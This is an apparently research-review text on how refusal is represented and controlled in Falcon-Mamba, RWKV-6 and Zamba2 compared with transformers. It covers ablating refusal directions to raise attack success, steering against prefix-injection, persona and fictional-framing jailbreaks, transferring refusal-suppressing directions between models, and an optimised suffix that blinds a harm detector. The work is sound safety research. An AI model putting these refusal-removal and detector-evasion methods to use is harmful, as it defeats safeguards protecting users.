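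One experiment tested whether the step size controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba by replacing it with a constant average. The model could still mix information across tokens, but it could no longer update its state more for some tokens than for others. It refused 23 of 24 test prompts, up from 22 before the change, and the probe on the block output still had an AUROC of 1.00. When $B$ was held constant instead, the model refused 20 prompts.

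A signal can therefore be readable without controlling refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness in dense models. The experiment used only 24 prompts, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also held only one quantity constant at a time, so evidence of harm could still have reached the output through the others or through the skip term $D x_t$.

### Removing and adding the direction

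Bosco and Srinivasan next computed the refusal direction at each layer's block output, averaging over the tokens of each prompt.

Removing this direction raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%, while removing a random perpendicular direction gave a rate of 9.0%. So refusal in Falcon-Mamba depends on the direction, but more than half of the requests still got no harmful answer after it was removed. The dense models behaved similarly. Removing each model's own refusal direction raised attack success from 2.5% to 50.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.5% to 50.0% in Mistral-7B.

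To induce refusal, Bosco and Srinivasan added the direction to the block output at eight layers throughout the reply. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 12% to 86%. These prompts sounded harmful, so this was an easier test than that of Arditi and colleagues, who made models refuse ordinary instructions. Bosco and Srinivasan report that a random direction of the same scale did not control refusal.

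### The matched-strength control

The same kind of steering had failed with a direction computed from the residual stream. The residual stream might have been a bad place to add a direction, the direction itself might have been bad, or the strength might have been wrong, since activations in Falcon-Mamba's residual stream are about eight times as large as the block output.

To separate these explanations, they kept the absolute strength the same and varied where they computed the direction and where they added it (the write site). The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 100 harmful requests under prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to begin its reply by agreeing. Without steering, the rate was about 98% in both models. For Mistral, the write site is the attention output.

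| Direction computed at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6.0 | 23.0 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100.0 | 48.0 |

The first two results for Falcon-Mamba must match because a layer adds its block output $y$ to the stream $x$. Adding $u$ to the output gives $x + (y + u)$, which equals $(x + y) + u$, the result of adding $u$ to the stream afterwards. In Mistral the two can differ because the feed-forward network in the same layer receives a change to the attention output but not a change made after the layer has finished. The gap between 15.0% and 23.0% is within the margin of error, though larger gaps appeared at other strengths.

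The useful comparison is therefore between directions. In Falcon-Mamba, the direction computed from the residual stream gave 100% attack success, but mostly because it made the text incoherent. In a larger test of the same residual-stream method, only 10.5% of replies to harmful prompts under prefix injection were coherent, and the judge had counted the rest, which were repetitive, as compliance. The 100% measures how often the model failed to refuse, and most of those replies would have been useless to an attacker. In Mistral, the residual-stream direction still cut attack success by half.

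The residual stream accumulates every earlier layer's output, which may explain why the directions differ. Let $d_j$ be the harmful mean minus the harmless mean at layer $j$'s block output, and let $d_0$ be the same difference in the input to the first layer. Averages add, so after layer $l$ the difference in the residual stream is

$$d_{\text{stream}} = d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_l$$

Suppose earlier layers contribute $(6, 0)$, mostly from the topic and wording of the prompts, and the current layer contributes $(0, 2)$, which promotes refusal. The sum is $(6, 2)$. Pushing the activation a distance of 4 along this sum moves it about 3.8 in the first coordinate and only 1.3 in the second. Pushing it the same distance along the current layer's contribution moves it only in the second coordinate. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test whether differences carried over from earlier layers cause the failure.

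The comparison also favoured the write site somewhat, because the strength was chosen to suit the direction computed there. At half that strength, the residual-stream direction lowered Falcon-Mamba's attack success to 41.0%. In a separate test on 40 prompts that also checked for coherence, the best setting lowered attack success from 100% to only 82.5%. So the residual-stream direction contains some usable refusal signal, but its range of safe strengths is much narrower.

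Steering can work well at a site where tokens do not exchange information. In both Llama and Mistral, a direction from the feed-forward output, which processes each token separately, also restored refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, steering only the skip term lowered attack success from 100% to 17.5%, though refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13.3% to 43.3%. These results suggest that a direction works well because it comes from one layer's new output, whichever part of the layer produces it. They do not show that refusal can do without the scan, because the input to a late layer already contains information from other tokens.

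### Why residual-stream directions work in dense models

The failure in Falcon-Mamba seems to conflict with work on dense transformers, where researchers have used residual-stream directions successfully since 2024. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict.

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from the tokens just after the instruction, at every layer, and kept the one that worked best when they tested removing and adding it. Bosco and Srinivasan averaged over the prompt's tokens and chose layers mainly by how well a probe could detect harm there. A probe can detect harm even where it does not control refusal, so Bosco and Srinivasan's method is more likely to pick up a direction that represents the request's content.

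The interventions also differed in strength. Arditi and colleagues added the unscaled difference of means at one layer, which moves a typical harmless activation to about where harmful ones lie. Bosco and Srinivasan added vectors of a chosen length at eight layers, so the total change could push the residual stream well outside its usual range.

The task was also harder in Falcon-Mamba, where adding the direction had to overcome a jailbreak that pushed the model to comply. In the dense-model experiments, including those by Cheng and colleagues, it only had to make a model refuse harmless instructions. As Wang and colleagues point out, success at adding a direction does not by itself show that one direction controls a behaviour reliably. The direction could also still have an effect even if adding it at one strength fails.

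Bosco and Srinivasan's results on Llama support this reading. Weak steering along the residual-stream direction lowered attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text fully coherent. Steering twice as strongly raised attack success to 100% and began to make the text incoherent. The missing experiment is to run the original selection procedure on Falcon-Mamba's residual stream and add the selected vector at one layer. If that restored refusal under a jailbreak, the direction could be found without using the write site, though the write site would be more convenient.

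### Steering against three jailbreaks

For the main test, Bosco and Srinivasan combined steering with a detector. A linear probe checks the prompt once. If it flags harm, the model is steered towards refusal for the whole reply, and otherwise it runs unchanged. The detector flagged every jailbroken harmful prompt in the Llama and Mistral tests. In Falcon-Mamba, attacks succeeded equally often with the detector and with steering always on. The results therefore measure the effect of steering on harmful requests, and the detector is meant to keep steering from affecting harmless ones.

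Besides prefix injection, they tested persona roleplay, which asks the model to play a character without rules, and fictional framing, which presents the request as part of a story. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after steering, on 200 harmful requests per jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Falcon-Mamba | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0 → 5.0 | 28.0 → 2.0 | 96.0 → 15.0 |
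| Persona roleplay | 81.5 → 30.0 | 0.5 → 0.0 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0 → 16.5 | 19.5 → 1.0 | 96.5 → 81.5 |

The Falcon-Mamba results are good evidence that the direction can cause refusal even under a jailbreak. A second judge from a different model family gave still lower rates after steering: 2.0%, 23.0% and 10.0%. Llama resisted most of the jailbreaks without steering, so its results are less informative. In Mistral, steering worked well only against prefix injection and made persona roleplay more successful. The Mamba model was therefore easier to steer towards refusal than Mistral, one of the two transformers.

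All these replies were at most 64 tokens long. When the researchers allowed 256 tokens, attack success in Falcon-Mamba was 17.5% under prefix injection, with only 10.5% of replies coherent, and 55.0% under persona roleplay, with only 23.5% coherent. Weaker steering kept the text coherent but did not reduce attack success, and no strength they tried did both. The write-site direction can start a refusal, but there is no evidence yet that it can sustain a coherent one. Over a longer reply, it breaks the text about as badly as the residual-stream direction does in a short one.

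### Why persona roleplay resists

In Falcon-Mamba, 169 of the 200 steered replies to persona-roleplay prompts opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13 without steering. At least 28 of the 200 then went back to answering. Stronger steering stopped this but made the text degenerate.

Bosco and Srinivasan computed a second direction, for the persona, from how the roleplay wrapper changed activations on harmful prompts. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.30. In one version of the experiment, adding the refusal direction alone lowered the attack success rate from 81.5% to 38.0%, suppressing the persona direction alone lowered it to 79.5%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. Refusal in this model therefore depends on what else is active, and a single direction was not enough to control it under this jailbreak.

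The same combination reveals another difference between the write site and the residual stream. Under a stronger persona jailbreak, it lowered Mistral's attack success from 97.0% to 5.0% at the attention output, but left it at 100% in the residual stream. At the attention output the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.02. In the residual stream it was 0.76, so suppressing the persona also removes part of the push towards refusal. The part that remains along the refusal direction is

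$$1 - 0.76^2 \approx 0.42$$

or 42% of the original push. The overlap would weaken steering considerably, but it does not cancel the push, so it may not be the whole reason for the failure.

### Steering compared with a fixed refusal

As a defence, the steering worked no better than a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. Under prefix injection, both reduced attack success from 100% to zero, measured by checking replies for refusal phrases. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the unmodified model refused 32.5%, the steered model 46.3%, and the model with the fixed refusal 47.5%. Most of the increase came from the detector's false alarms, which affected 21% of those prompts. The fixed refusal also works for replies of any length. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that the two methods tied as defences and present the steering as a test of what causes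 refusal.

The detector is also easier to attack than the steering. They searched for text that would lower the detector's score when added to a harmful prompt. Adding this text cut the share of harmful prompts flagged from 100% to zero and raised attack success from 6.7% to 95.0%. The text diluted the average score over the prompt, and giving more weight to the most harmful-looking tokens restored detection. When they instead optimised the text against the steering, with the detector still in place, 1.0% of attacks on Falcon-Mamba succeeded, compared with 15.0% with the defence off.

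### Replication on Falcon3-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the main experiments on Falcon3-Mamba-7B. Harm could again be read from the step size, with an AUROC of 1.00. Removing the model's refusal direction raised attack success on plain harmful requests from zero to 42.0%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Steering at the block output lowered attack success from 56.0% to 4.5% under fictional framing and from 13.0% to zero under persona roleplay.

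Steering with a direction from the residual stream, at the same layers and strength, reduced attack success under fictional framing only to 45.0%. Attack success was also 45.0% at a quarter of that strength, so excessive strength is less likely to explain the weak effect here than in Falcon-Mamba. The choice of layers also mattered. When the researchers selected layers by the rule that had worked for Falcon-Mamba, only 65.5% of the steered replies were coherent at the original strength.

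The paper describes the second model as independently trained, but both models belong to the Falcon family and may share data or training methods. The replication makes it unlikely that the finding is specific to one set of weights. It is weaker evidence about Mamba models from other developers, and the only one tried, Codestral-Mamba, refused too rarely to test the finding.

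## Testing whether Mamba and transformer models share one refusal representation

Bosco and Srinivasan used a linear map to carry a refusal direction from Llama into Falcon-Mamba. Removing the mapped direction made Falcon-Mamba answer about as many harmful requests as removing its own refusal direction did. They conclude that the two models share one refusal representation. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because they fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts. Such a fit can line up the two refusal directions even if the models otherwise have little in common.

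### Why two refusal directions are hard to compare

Finding a difference of means in two models shows only that each model's activations differ on average between harmful and harmless prompts. The models might still organise harmful requests differently. For example, one might represent fraud as close to theft, while the other represents it as close to hacking.

The directions also use unrelated coordinates, since the seventh number in a Llama activation has no fixed connection to the seventh number in a Falcon-Mamba activation. Without a map between the coordinates, the source and target directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.01. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because directions from two identical models could have an equally low similarity if the coordinates were shuffled. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes copying a steering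 vector from a text-diffusion model directly into Llama 3, which did not work, according to Bosco and Srinivasan.

Comparing the two models fairly therefore requires a map between their sets of coordinates. To find one, researchers run both models on the same prompts and look for a function that turns the source model's activation for each prompt into the target model's activation.

### How a flexible map can create a match

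Bosco and Srinivasan's more flexible map was a matrix $W$ fitted by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries. For two models with 4,096 numbers per activation, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. The researchers typically fitted it on 250 prompts.

Suppose $W$ fits every prompt exactly. Linear maps preserve averages, so if $\mu$ is the mean on harmful prompts and $\nu$ the mean on harmless ones,

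$$W(\mu_{\text{source}} - \nu_{\text{source}}) = \mu_{\text{target}} - \nu_{\text{target}}$$

The map then turns the source's refusal direction into the target's, regardless of what else the models have in common. The ridge penalty makes the fit inexact but doesn't remove this bias. Even random source directions, once mapped, had cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

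Nonlinear maps are even more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a task those models could not do.

### Restricting the map to a rotation

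To limit this freedom, Bosco and Srinivasan also used an orthogonal Procrustes map. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the source and target activations for prompt $i$. The map is the matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|R s_i - t_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I$$

For any two vectors $a$ and $b$, the constraint gives

$$(Ra)^{\top}(Rb) = a^{\top}R^{\top}R\,b = a^{\top}b$$

So $R$ preserves every length and angle. It can rotate or reflect the space, but it can't stretch it.

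To find $R$, expand the squares. Since $\|Rs_i\| = \|s_i\|$, only the term $-2\sum_i t_i^{\top}Rs_i$ depends on $R$, and the best $R$ makes $\sum_i t_i^{\top}Rs_i$ as large as possible. Next, combine the pairs into one matrix and take its singular value decomposition:

$$M = \sum_i t_i s_i^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the target space, the $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the source space, and no $\sigma_k$ is negative. Substituting gives

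$$\sum_i t_i^{\top}Rs_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k^{\top}Rv_k$$

Each $u_k^{\top}Rv_k$ is the dot product of two unit vectors, so it cannot exceed 1. All of them reach 1 when $R$ turns every $v_k$ into $u_k$, so the solution is

$$R = \sum_k u_k v_k^{\top} = UV^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ have the $u_k$ and $v_k$ as columns.

For example, suppose two prompts give source activations $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and target activations $(0,2)$ and $(-1,0)$. Then

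$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $R$ is a quarter turn anticlockwise, and it fits both pairs exactly. If the second target activation is changed to $(-1,2)$, no rotation can fit both pairs, because the source activations are at right angles and the target ones are not. The best rotation turns the space by about 68 degrees and sends $(0,1)$ to about $(-0.93, 0.37)$, far from $(-1,2)$. An unrestricted linear map would still fit both pairs exactly.

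*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the general condition that a rotation fits exactly only if the dot products among the source vectors match those among the target vectors, up to one overall scale.

Llama, Mistral and both Falcon Mamba models have activations of width 4,096, so $R$ is square for transfers between them. The hybrid Zamba2 has a width of 3,584. For a transfer from one of these models into Zamba2, the same formula gives a rectangular matrix that rotates a 3,584-dimensional part of the larger space and discards the rest.

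The rotation worked only after the researchers standardised each coordinate by its own spread. With raw activations, the coordinates with the largest values dominated the fit. The refusal directions mapped from Llama and Mistral then had cosine similarities of only 0.68 and 0.35 to Falcon-Mamba's own, and removing them barely affected refusal. After standardising, the similarity was 0.998. The full mapping between raw activations therefore also rescales the coordinates, by amounts determined by each model's own activations.

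### Carrying a harm probe into Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear probe to detect harmful prompts from Llama's activations, rotated it, and applied it to Falcon-Mamba's activations. The rotated probe and a probe trained directly on Falcon-Mamba both scored an AUROC of 1.00 on ordinary prompts and on prompt pairs matched for wording. When the researchers fitted the rotation by pairing Llama and Falcon-Mamba activations from different prompts, the rotated probe's AUROC fell to 0.33.

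Scores of 1.00 cannot show differences between the probes, so they also ran a harder test with the eight categories of harm in XSTest. They fitted the probes and the rotation on seven categories and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each category. The carried and native probes both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, the carried probe scored 0.75 and the native probe 0.78. Their scores correlated at 0.99 across categories, whether the carried probe came from Llama or Mistral. The carried probe also beat one carried by a mismatched rotation in all 16 tests.

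Bosco and Srinivasan scored the carried probe on the target model's activations, so if the rotation had simply turned Llama's probe into Falcon-Mamba's, both probes would score poorly on the same categories. They are therefore wrong to argue that a map that had merely found the target's own refusal direction would not reproduce which categories are hard for the target.

A rotation could do this without any detailed resemblance between the models. Suppose half of the $n$ prompts are harmful, and centre the activations so that they average zero. If $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the two models' refusal directions, then

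$$M = \frac{n}{4}\,r_t r_s^{\top} + E$$

where $E$ comes from differences among prompts of the same kind. If harm accounts for most of what the paired activations have in common, the first term dominates, and the best rotation turns $r_s$ almost exactly towards $r_t$. The similarity of 0.998 is about what this would produce.

The mismatched-prompt control doesn't rule this out. Its AUROC of 0.33 suggests that the shuffle paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would destroy the first term. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups. If the carried probe still averaged 0.95, its success would come from the labels rather than from a detailed match between the models.

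### Removing the carried direction

In the causal test, Bosco and Srinivasan used the flexible map to transfer a refusal direction from one model to another, then removed that direction while the second model responded to plain harmful requests. They tested three pairs of models, transferring each way. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Transfer | Nothing removed | Target's own direction removed | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed |
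|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

The carried direction had a large effect in every case. Where it had more effect than the target model's own direction, 77% to 100% of the replies passed a coherence check, so incoherent replies explain little of the difference.

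The random control confirms that the target's refusal direction matters, but not that the source model supplied it. The researchers sent a random direction through the same map, then subtracted any part along the target's refusal direction, because the map tended to add some. They did not subtract that part from the carried direction. In the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, a random direction without this subtraction had made the effect look non-specific.

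Removing the refusal direction that the rotation carried into Falcon-Mamba raised attack success to 44.0% when the direction came from Llama and 45.0% when it came from Mistral, and all the replies were coherent. The rotation thus did slightly better than the flexible map. Similarly, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that steering vectors carried by a Procrustes map came closer to native performance than those carried by ordinary linear regression.

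But removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the target model's own refusal direction should have almost the same effect as removing the model's own. The causal result therefore adds little to the earlier finding that Falcon-Mamba's own direction controls refusal. There is also no comparable evidence for rotation into transformers. When Falcon-Mamba's direction was rotated into Mistral, attack success reached 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the replies were coherent.

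Adding the carried direction also worked better in Falcon-Mamba. With the flexible map, adding the direction carried from Llama lowered attack success under a jailbreak from 97.0% to 28.5%, and adding the one from Mistral lowered it to 29.5%. Adding the direction helped little in the transformers, which Bosco and Srinivasan attribute to adding it in the residual stream instead of at the write site.

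### Detecting harm with few labelled prompts

Carrying a direction over from Llama to Falcon-Mamba could save work if it takes fewer labelled examples than estimating a new one. To test this, Bosco and Srinivasan gave two methods the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts. One computed a difference of means in Falcon-Mamba. The other used the prompts to fit a flexible map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, then carried over a direction already estimated in Llama from many labelled examples. The researchers tested whether each method could detect a category of harm missing from the labelled prompts.

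The carried direction did better than the direction computed from scratch with every number of labels. With 4 labels, the average AUROC was 0.78 for the carried direction and 0.75 for the other; with 64, it was 0.92 and 0.87. With 64 labels and a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the carried direction flagged 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed from scratch. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

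This is better evidence that Llama contributes something, since both methods had the same labels in the target model. However, the difference of means is a weak detector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three transformers. Plain differences of means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89, while directions adjusted for within-class variation reached 0.96 to 0.98.

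The ridge map makes a somewhat similar adjustment. It builds the carried direction as a weighted sum of the target's activations on the labelled prompts, with weights that depend on Llama's activations. A difference of means weights all prompts of the same kind equally. Part of the gain may therefore come from better weighting, so a regularised probe trained on the same few prompts would be a fairer baseline.

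### Maps fitted on general text

Fitting the map on text unrelated to harm would avoid much of the problem with labels. Sadeghi and Becker did this for other concepts, using 12,800 neutral texts. Probes transferred between their three transformers kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing, and transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect. They fitted the maps without labelled examples of truthfulness or sentiment, so the transfers are good evidence that the models encode these concepts in corresponding ways. But they caution that transfer tests what a direction does in the target, not whether two representations are identical.

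In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained activation maps between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on general instructions, then used them to transfer refusal-suppressing interventions from one model to another. Their map raised attack success more than the simpler maps they tested, but it was nonlinear and combined many layers, so its success does not show that a rotation would be enough.

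Murphy and Brostow provide the best evidence that rotations can map directions between language models. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They then fitted rotations between models using the directions for 6,000 words. On 300 other words, the rotations achieved 92% of the best linear map's steering performance.

None of these three studies includes a Mamba model. The most useful next experiment would fit a rotation between Llama and Falcon-Mamba on harmless text alone, use it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, and remove that direction there. If Falcon-Mamba then answered about 40% of harmful requests, the labels could not explain the match.

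### A shared representation and a shared mechanism

Even if that experiment succeeded, it would not show why the representations are similar. Llama, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba all learned from large collections of text, and their developers probably used similar examples to teach them to refuse. The tests also relied mainly on plain English requests. Testing models trained on very different data, or taught to refuse different things, would help separate the effect of the data from any tendency of different architectures to learn the same representation.

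The probe tests also concern harmfulness rather than refusal, so a carried harm probe might work even in Codestral-Mamba, which rarely refuses.

Two models share a representation if their activations arrange the same prompts in corresponding ways. To share a mechanism, they would also need corresponding steps that detect harm, write the refusal direction and turn it into a refusal. Falcon-Mamba has no attention heads, so it must at least move information between tokens differently from Llama.

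Transformers can differ in this respect too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies the attention heads most closely associated with a refusal direction in three models. These heads were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen models, but spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through the Gemma model.

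## Refusal in RWKV and hybrid models

Refusal directions also influence behaviour in RWKV, a recurrent model without Mamba's selective scan, and in Zamba2, which combines Mamba layers with attention. The evidence is fairly strong for Zamba2's Mamba layers but weaker for RWKV, where removing a random direction also seemed to undo many refusals. Most of the evidence comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who ran their main tests on one version of each model.

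### How RWKV carries context

*Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein et al., 2024) introduced RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, the two versions used in refusal research. Each RWKV block has a time-mixing part, which replaces attention, and a channel-mixing part, which resembles a feed-forward network. Both parts add their outputs to the residual stream, so each block writes to it in two places.

Both parts start with a token shift, which blends the current token's vector with the previous one:

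$$\tilde x_t = x_t + m \odot (x_{t-1} - x_t)$$

Here $m$ contains one weight per coordinate, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. A weight of 0.25 gives 75% of the current token and 25% of the previous one. In RWKV-6's time mixing, the weights also depend on the two tokens.

A token shift reaches back only one token, so time mixing also keeps a longer memory in a matrix $S$. From the blended vectors, it computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a readout vector $q_t$, all written as rows. Leaving out a normalisation, a gate and a final linear map, each head then computes

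$$o_t = q_t\big(S_{t-1} + \mathrm{diag}(u)\,k_t^{\top}v_t\big), \qquad S_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top}v_t$$

The numbers in $w_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how quickly the memory decays, while $u$ gives the current token a separate weight. RWKV-5 uses the same decay for every token, but RWKV-6 computes the decay from the input, much as Mamba computes its step size.

Suppose a token has the key $(1,0)$ and the value $(3,1)$. It adds a matrix with rows $(3,1)$ and $(0,0)$ to the memory. A later token with the readout vector $(1,0)$ retrieves the first row, while one with $(0,1)$ retrieves nothing. If each update keeps 90% of the memory, then after ten more updates the readout vector $(1,0)$ retrieves only about $(1.05, 0.35)$.

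### Affine editing

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, tried to remove the refusal direction from the chat-tuned RWKV-5 model that Paulo and colleagues had steered, but plain ablation made the model produce nonsense.

Ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, which makes sense if zero means "no refusal". But activations on harmless prompts may lie far from zero along that direction. Affine editing therefore uses the harmless average $\nu$ as its reference point:

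$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x + \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}\nu + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the component along $r$ takes its average value on harmless prompts. With $\alpha = 1$ it takes its average value on harmful ones, because $r$ is the difference between the two averages.

Suppose the harmless average is 50 along the refusal direction and the harmful average is 54. Ablation moves both a typical harmful prompt and a typical harmless prompt to 0. The harmful prompt moves by 54, which is more than 13 times the gap between the averages. Affine editing with $\alpha = 0$ moves the harmful prompt to 50 and leaves the harmless prompt at 50. If the harmless average were already near zero, the two edits would be almost identical. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was too strong an intervention in RWKV-5 but not in Llama 2.

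With affine editing, RWKV-5 stayed coherent and began to comply with a harmful request. The researchers illustrate the contrast using only replies to that request, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It was an early sign that intervening on a residual-stream direction could suppress refusal in a recurrent model, and that an ablation might fail because of the method used.

The method also gave more consistent control in Llama 3 8B. When the researchers only added the refusal direction, the strength needed to cause refusal depended on the prompt. With affine editing, the same $\alpha$ had much more similar effects on harmful and harmless prompts.

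### Removing and adding the direction in RWKV-6

Bosco and Srinivasan mapped a refusal direction from Llama into RWKV-6, using the same kind of rotation as for Falcon-Mamba, and removed it at the time-mixing output. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from 3.0% to 54.7%, compared with 32.3% when they removed a random direction.

With 300 prompts per condition, the difference between 54.7% and 32.3% is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the random direction reproduced more than half of the rise in RWKV-6, whereas it had no such effect in Falcon-Mamba. Much of the measured effect in RWKV-6 may therefore come from disturbing the time-mixing output in general.

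The judge may also have overstated the random direction's effect. Two human raters checked a small sample and rated 60.7% of 28 replies as harmful when the carried direction was removed, but only 5.9% of 17 when the random one was removed. If those rates held in a larger sample, the evidence for the refusal direction would be much stronger. Searching for refusal phrases also gave a wide gap, 28.3% against 0.7%, but that method missed replies that opened with an apology and then complied.

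The transferred direction had a cosine similarity of 1.00 with RWKV-6's own refusal direction. As with Falcon-Mamba, the experiment therefore tests whether the model's own direction matters, and adds little evidence that RWKV-6 shares a representation with Llama.

The steering result comes from only 40 prompts. Adding the refusal direction at the time-mixing output lowered the success rate of prefix-injection attacks from 47.5% (19 attacks) to 27.5% (11 attacks). The 95% confidence intervals overlap (33% to 63% before steering, 16% to 43% after).

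A second test at the same site scaled the push to the typical size of the activations. The refusal direction lowered attack success to 17.5%, while a random direction raised it to 82.5%. Nearly all replies were coherent in both cases. This is better evidence that the direction matters, but it also shows that RWKV-6 is sensitive to changes at that site. At the channel-mixing output, the refusal direction lowered attack success to 7.5%, but a random direction lowered it to 15.0%, so most of that effect was not specific to refusal.

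Adding a refusal vector four times as large as the typical activation in the residual stream left attack success unchanged at 47.5%. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the refusal direction computed in the residual stream is inert. But a random vector of the same size also had no effect, so the test provides little evidence about the refusal direction in particular.

It is surprising that such a large change did nothing, because later layers read the residual stream and a vector that large should dominate their input. In RWKV-5, removing one component of the stream was enough to produce nonsense. The two versions differ, but a fault in how the researchers applied the edit to RWKV-6 would also explain the result.

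The detector flagged every plain harmful prompt but none of the same prompts inside a persona-roleplay jailbreak, so steering never started on the jailbreaks. When the researchers applied steering anyway, adding the refusal direction lowered attack success from 19.0% to 8.0%, but suppressing the persona direction raised it to 77.5%. Doing both gave 57.0%. Doing both had worked best in Falcon-Mamba, so that defence does not carry over to RWKV-6.

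### How Zamba2 combines Mamba and attention

*The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models built mainly from Mamba-2 layers. The 7-billion-parameter version also has two attention blocks, each with its own feed-forward network. Of its 81 layers, 13, spaced at intervals, call the two blocks alternately and reuse their weights each time. These blocks are "shared" between layers and are unrelated to the shared experts in MoE models.

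The attention output takes an unusual route. Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *Zamba*, the report on the original model, give it as

$$y_l = \mathrm{Lin}_l\big(\mathrm{Block}([x_l, x_0])\big), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Mamba}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l + y_l)\big)$$

The attention block takes the current residual stream $x_l$ and the initial token vector $x_0$ as input. A layer-specific linear map turns its output into $y_l$, which goes into the next Mamba layer's input, where $\mathrm{LN}$ normalises it together with the residual stream. Only the Mamba layer's output is then added to the stream.

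Glorioso and colleagues list no change to this route for Zamba2, so it probably still applies. If so, the Mamba output writes directly to the residual stream, while the attention output affects it only through a Mamba layer, but Bosco and Srinivasan treat both as write sites.

### Why removal and steering give different results in Zamba2

The table shows percentages from Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments on Zamba2-7B. The first two results columns show attack success on plain harmful requests after a direction is removed. The third shows attack success under prefix injection when a detector turns on steering towards refusal. The last shows how often the model refuses harmless prompts when steering is always on.

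| Site | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed | Prefix injection, steered | Harmless prompts refused, always steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.9 | 8.9 | 31.7 | 11.0 |
| Mamba output | 93.3 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 63.0 |
| Attention output | 16.7 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 |

Removing the direction at the Mamba output undid most refusals, while removing it at the attention output had a small effect that could be due to chance. Steering, however, worked at both outputs.

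These results are compatible because a signal added at a site can cause refusal even if refusal does not normally depend on that site. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal exceeds 5, and the Mamba layers contribute 8 while attention contributes 1. The model still refuses if the attention signal is removed, since 8 remains, but complies if the Mamba signal is removed, since only 1 remains. If a jailbreak instead cuts the total to 3, adding 4 at either site raises it to 7 and restores refusal.

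Zamba2's design makes this explanation more plausible, because a signal added at the attention output goes straight into a Mamba layer. The steering there was also very strong. When it was always on, Zamba2 refused 99% of harmless prompts, so the fall to 0% attack success does not show that the attention blocks normally play a large part in refusal.

The removal results at the Mamba and attention outputs are hard to compare directly. Bosco and Srinivasan tested several removal strengths at the Mamba output because the first made many replies incoherent. That first strength gave 100% attack success with the carried direction and 85.0% with a random one. At the attention output, they used the strength that had suited steering, and a stronger intervention might have undone more refusals.

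The clearest evidence for the Mamba output comes from a weaker removal that left every reply coherent. Removing the carried direction gave an attack success rate of 60.0%, compared with 5.0% for the random direction, on 60 prompts each.

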